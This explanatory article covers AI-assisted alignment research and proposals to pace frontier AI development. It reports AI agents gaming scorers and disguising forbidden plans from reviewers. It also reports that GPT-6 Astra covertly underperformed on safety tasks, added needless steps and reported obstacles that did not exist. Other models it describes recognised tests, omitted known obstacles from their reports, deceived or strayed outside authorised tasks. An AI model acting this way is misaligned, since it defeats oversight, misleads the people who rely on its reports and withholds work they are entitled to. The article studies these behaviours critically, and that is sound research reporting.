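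Carlsmith agrees that mistakes in alignment can do more harm, but notes that bad evaluation also holds back capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to improve evaluation. That incentive is weaker for mistakes that customers will never notice, such as an error in a paper on superintelligence.

#### Human review and work in sequence

Even when people can check the research, checking takes time. If human review takes up a quarter of the time spent on a safety project today, AI can make the project at most four times as fast unless people review less of it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to produce so much research that reviewers will be under pressure to hurry.

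Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose that AI help arrives 0.4 years before the dangerous system, as in the example, and that a fault appears only after an agent has worked for five days. If researchers need each result before they can design the next test, they have time for 29 rounds of testing, however many AI researchers they have. If 2 of the 8 remaining years of safety work can't go any faster, and AI does the rest at ten times the speed, the work takes 2.6 years, an overall speed-up of about threefold.

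Ord expects self-improvement to speed up capabilities more than safety research. His view comes from a broader argument by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) about work that creates risks and work that reduces them. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. They think attack and defence could keep pace in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity.

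Technical alignment research is also mostly digital, so this version of the argument applies more to laws, public debate and physical defences. For alignment, the stronger reason to expect a lag is that results are hard to check. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen also expects AI to speed up capabilities more than alignment, and adds that human oversight breaks down as automated research grows.

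### What automated researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether AI can do alignment research. The test was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, people may soon face that problem in practice, since models could write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

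Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. On the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The student learned from the teacher's answers, some of which were wrong. The researchers measured how far it nevertheless got towards the score it would have reached by learning from correct answers:

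performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent, a student taught with correct answers scores 80, and a student taught by the teacher scores 70, the method has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

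The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers only adapted existing methods, while the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. The agents also cheated. One way was to change a single answer and check whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a separate set of coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked and ignored the teacher. The research team had not predicted these tricks, and when it blocked some, the agents found others.

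A fairer test is whether the ideas work elsewhere. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods in training Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough.

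The researchers spent far less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. For now, this is evidence against the worry that human review will cancel out most of the speed-up. But if developers reward agents only for results, the researchers expect the agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They also think the main bottleneck is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing tests that agents can't exploit.

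#### Could AI align its own successor?

In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten known faults in a small model. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. The best methods closed between 26 percent (flattery) and 96 percent (gaming a reward) of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on somewhat larger models.

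For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these faults. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking about six hours on average. But the researchers could not test and refine their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

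One experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 percent.

This is an impressive result for two and a half days' work, but it is further from full automation than it looks. People had already given the early version some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also repeatedly adjusted its data to do well in the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

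Another version of the paper has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents had a definition of each fault and a score to improve. They could not have worked on a new fault in a stronger model if nobody had described it. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes, but worse faults may appear only when a model works for days.

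Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the automated reviewer would approve it. No cheating attempt became one of the reported methods, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### A model that held back on safety research

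The plan also requires AI to make an honest effort. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff noticed Astra adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to measure sabotage by AI made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the findings at length.

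To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what explained the difference. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results.

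| Runs that OpenAI counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out runs where Astra's written reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out runs where the reasoning expresses even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious. Safety research often resembles misuse, for example when researchers train a model to evade a monitor so they can improve the monitor. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no evidence in Astra's written reasoning that it was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as part of a strategy, but the company could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

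OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda similarly said that an aligned model would just tell the user it did not want to help. A benign motive would make Astra less dangerous, but researchers would still lose the work, and they might conclude that a good method had failed.

If the same shortfall applied to all safety research, a tenfold speed-up would become roughly sixfold, and the pause in the example would grow from 0.4 to about 0.9 years. This is only a rough illustration, because a share of graded items does not measure research speed. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in only 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, because Astra usually did not write such decisions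 down and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training continued. This timing is a bigger problem for a plan in which each model helps to align the next, because anyone who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and assumed that its successor would be equally willing to help would have been wrong. OpenAI found that one automated grader tended to score silent withholding above both open refusal and full help, but could not establish that this grader caused the gap.

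Developers can respond by repeating the test on every new model and keeping an older one available for the work the new one avoids. Matched tasks take fairly little effort to run, but they work only if the model does not recognise the test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than the previous Astra model of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

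## Could development be slowed until the safety work is done?

Even if AI speeds up capabilities and safety research equally, a dangerous system may arrive before its safety work is complete, in which case developers need extra time to finish it. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. During 2026, people who run or work at the leading AI companies began to call for it.

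### From a letter to a speed limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow development yet. In a statement of support quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI likewise expected the need to do so to arise "at some point in the future".

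Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must immediately start slowing the improvement of their models so that safety work has time to catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea and called an AI takeover a "hoax".

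On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI companies, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. Regulators could also stop any model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

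His speed limit is the most direct response to a hard takeoff. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

This wait would only space out the rounds in which one AI model helps build the next, more like the delayed neutrons that slowed Fermi's chain reaction than a control rod. Amodei compares it to a control rod, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but a control rod absorbs neutrons, so each round of the reaction produces fewer. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete at most six rounds a year, and with a 90-day wait, at most four. By Ord's reasoning, a minimum time per round rules out a vertical asymptote, but four very large steps in a year could still be a hard takeoff.

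The delay would also be shorter than the wait, because the company can keep using older models for research. Suppose the old model makes capabilities research twice as fast as people alone, and the new one would make it four times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company does 180 days' worth of research instead of 360. The missing 180 days' worth takes 45 days at the new model's speed, so the 90-day wait delays the next system by about 45 days.

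Safety researchers could use the new model from the first day. If it sped up their work fourfold too, they would do 360 days' worth of work in those 90 days, twice as much as the capabilities researchers. This head start could matter more than the delay, provided the new model does the work as well as it can, which GPT-6 Astra did not always do.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Christiano has called for a stronger measure, a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Christiano argues partly that slowing down now would make it possible to brake later. Delay in agreeing on a limit matters more as research speeds up. If governments need three months to agree, companies make six months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and two and a half years' worth at ten times that pace. Chan and colleagues therefore call for companies to report on their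 research and for plans prepared in advance.

### What would a limit measure?

Ord has suggested limiting how much capabilities may rise each month. A cap of 1.2 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, would hold developers to roughly the trend since September 2024, however much research their AI did. It would also force them to improve AI in small steps, which would make tests on one model a better guide to the next. But developers would first have to agree on a measure that is hard to game.

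In November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so a lower number is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data but pointed out that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

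ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning and so produce more reward-seeking models. He would combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside evaluators. He also supports a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor.

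A combination of tests is harder to game than one number, but it is difficult to turn into a rule because somebody still has to decide whether to stop if a model passes three of the tests and fails the fourth.

### Would a trigger work in time?

Anthropic already has the kind of threshold a pacing agreement would need. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says its latest released model does not seem close to doing. The second is observing or expecting two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

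Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of 2 and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company held this view less confidently than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they had not.

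Available measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the 1.97 in Anthropic's private figures from 2, as the wide range of METR's own estimate shows. A company that is required to act only once it is sure it has passed 2 could therefore wait until the true figure was well above 2. Setting a lower trigger and accepting some false alarms would be safer.

Anthropic did not report the threshold as met in its stock-market filing until 10 November. If the July models had crossed it, the report came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months. In earlier versions of the filing, Anthropic had warned on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened.

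The policy lets Anthropic count expected progress as well as observed progress, and the November determination relied on expectations about future models. Using forecasts makes the warning earlier but harder to check, because METR could not publish them. On 5 November, McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised that the company would share its own analysis "in the coming weeks", ETV Bharat reports. The filing five days later gave the conclusion without that analysis.

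Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down, either. The policy's plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems, and testing alignment systematically. Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, but the threshold does not seem to have caused the delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the 26 October filing, two weeks before the determination, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

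### A release that safety tests stopped

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a developer has been willing to give up a product because of safety tests, despite strong competition.

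The decision is not evidence that OpenAI stopped using the model internally. A company can keep a model from customers and still let it write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 and two later unreleased models account for the acceleration that METR found. In a hard takeoff, internal use matters more than release because the feedback loop runs inside the company. This is why Amodei wants risk assessments to begin with training.

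OpenAI came closer to interrupting that loop in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the company was reacting to an accident, and nobody can count on an accident that is survivable and happens at the right time.

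### Would slowing down help, or make things worse?

A company that slows down alone may only lose its lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes, while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would solve this problem within the United States but would not bind China, whose models Amodei estimates are usually 6 to 12 months behind.

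If Chinese developers keep their present pace, each waiting period would shorten that lead. A nine-month lead would last six rounds if each 90-day wait shortened it by 45 days, as in the earlier example, or three if each shortened it by the full 90. Amodei wants to preserve the lead with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, especially if China itself would have to advance the frontier.

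Another objection is that large companies want rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made this charge when he called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint in September, when he suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, and its waiting period would burden the leaders most, so it would do little to keep newcomers out. The criticism that regulation protects incumbents applies better to compulsory testing. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* discusses the Frontier Act, a bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors. It would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion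 in AI development spending over three years. If only a few assessors qualify and each appointment takes months, a fast-growing company could become unable to compete. That is a reason to license enough assessors, but it does not bear on whether a speed limit would make AI safer.

#### Could outsiders check?

TechTrenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work during a wait. For example, a project that makes an agent better at following long instructions could count as alignment or capabilities research.

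Amodei proposes embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes them but says that companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. The redactions in METR's report support his claim. Evaluators could still confirm simple facts, such as when a training run began, without publishing anything about how the run works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how they divide their computing power.

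#### Would a pause store up a larger jump?

If chips accumulate during a pause on training large models, the first model after the pause could be much larger than the last one before it. Suppose a company's stock of chips doubles every year. After a two-year ban on larger training runs, its next run could use four times as much computing power. After a 90-day delay, it could use only about 19 percent more. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long ban that lets the stock of chips grow than against a short wait between models. Regulators could reduce the problem by also limiting the supply of chips, or by lifting a ban in stages.

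*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments, which tend to act only after a problem appears, can respond to what they see. One reader guessed that a six-month pause would lose about three months later on, because hardware would improve in the meantime. Another guessed that a month during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as a month before it. If both guesses are right, the pause would add six months of research time but remove the equivalent of thirty.

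Both numbers are guesses, and the argument against using up a pause too early dates from when GPT-4 was new. If AI has already doubled the pace at Anthropic, the valuable period may have begun, and the same reasoning then favours prolonging it. Waiting after each new model does this by giving researchers more time to study the most capable system yet.

#### Is an intelligence explosion the wrong thing to plan for?

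The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026 that slowing AI development can't deal with an intelligence explosion. If AI sets one off at some level of ability, he wrote, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks alignment research would be left behind as soon as the explosion began. In his view, only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and a complete halt is impossible.

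A few extra years help little if the safety work can't be finished even with them, but they may be all that developers need if it can. In the earlier example with two research speeds, a pause of 0.4 to 2.3 years was enough. Smith also considers only a slower approach to the explosion, whereas a waiting period after each round would lengthen the explosion itself. Ten one-month rounds take ten months, but with a 75-day wait after each they could take up to 35 months, though less if older models did much of the work during the waits.

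Smith's stronger point is that AI could become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In three years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls that an explosion. Steady progress at this speed could produce dangerous systems within a few years, so a policy that takes effect only when research accelerates might never apply to them. This is a good reason to tie safety requirements to what a model can do, as Amodei's capability thresholds would, and to use the waiting period as a supplement.

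Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders agree that slowing down is not enough, but they want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz notes that this objection applies to a pause by only one side, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody.

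### What companies have agreed to so far

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The table shows these deadlines and the main steps individual companies have announced.

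| Company | Voluntary step | Effect on the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | None directly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Admit embedded outside evaluators | None directly |
| Anthropic | Start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late | A single delay, which the company may extend |
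| Anthropic | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | A short delay in each round |

Minimum standards for internal controls under the accord are due by 31 January 2027. Pachocki's common limits on loss are still a proposal.

Anthropic's two delays are the only steps in the table that slow capabilities research, and both are modest. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. The pretraining delay leaves other ways to improve a model, and by Kaplan's figures three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's index with almost no change in pretraining loss. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development has continued. Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its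 models, and is moving more than 100 others.

Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says that self-regulation is not enough. Several bills before Congress in September would have required some restraint. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down.
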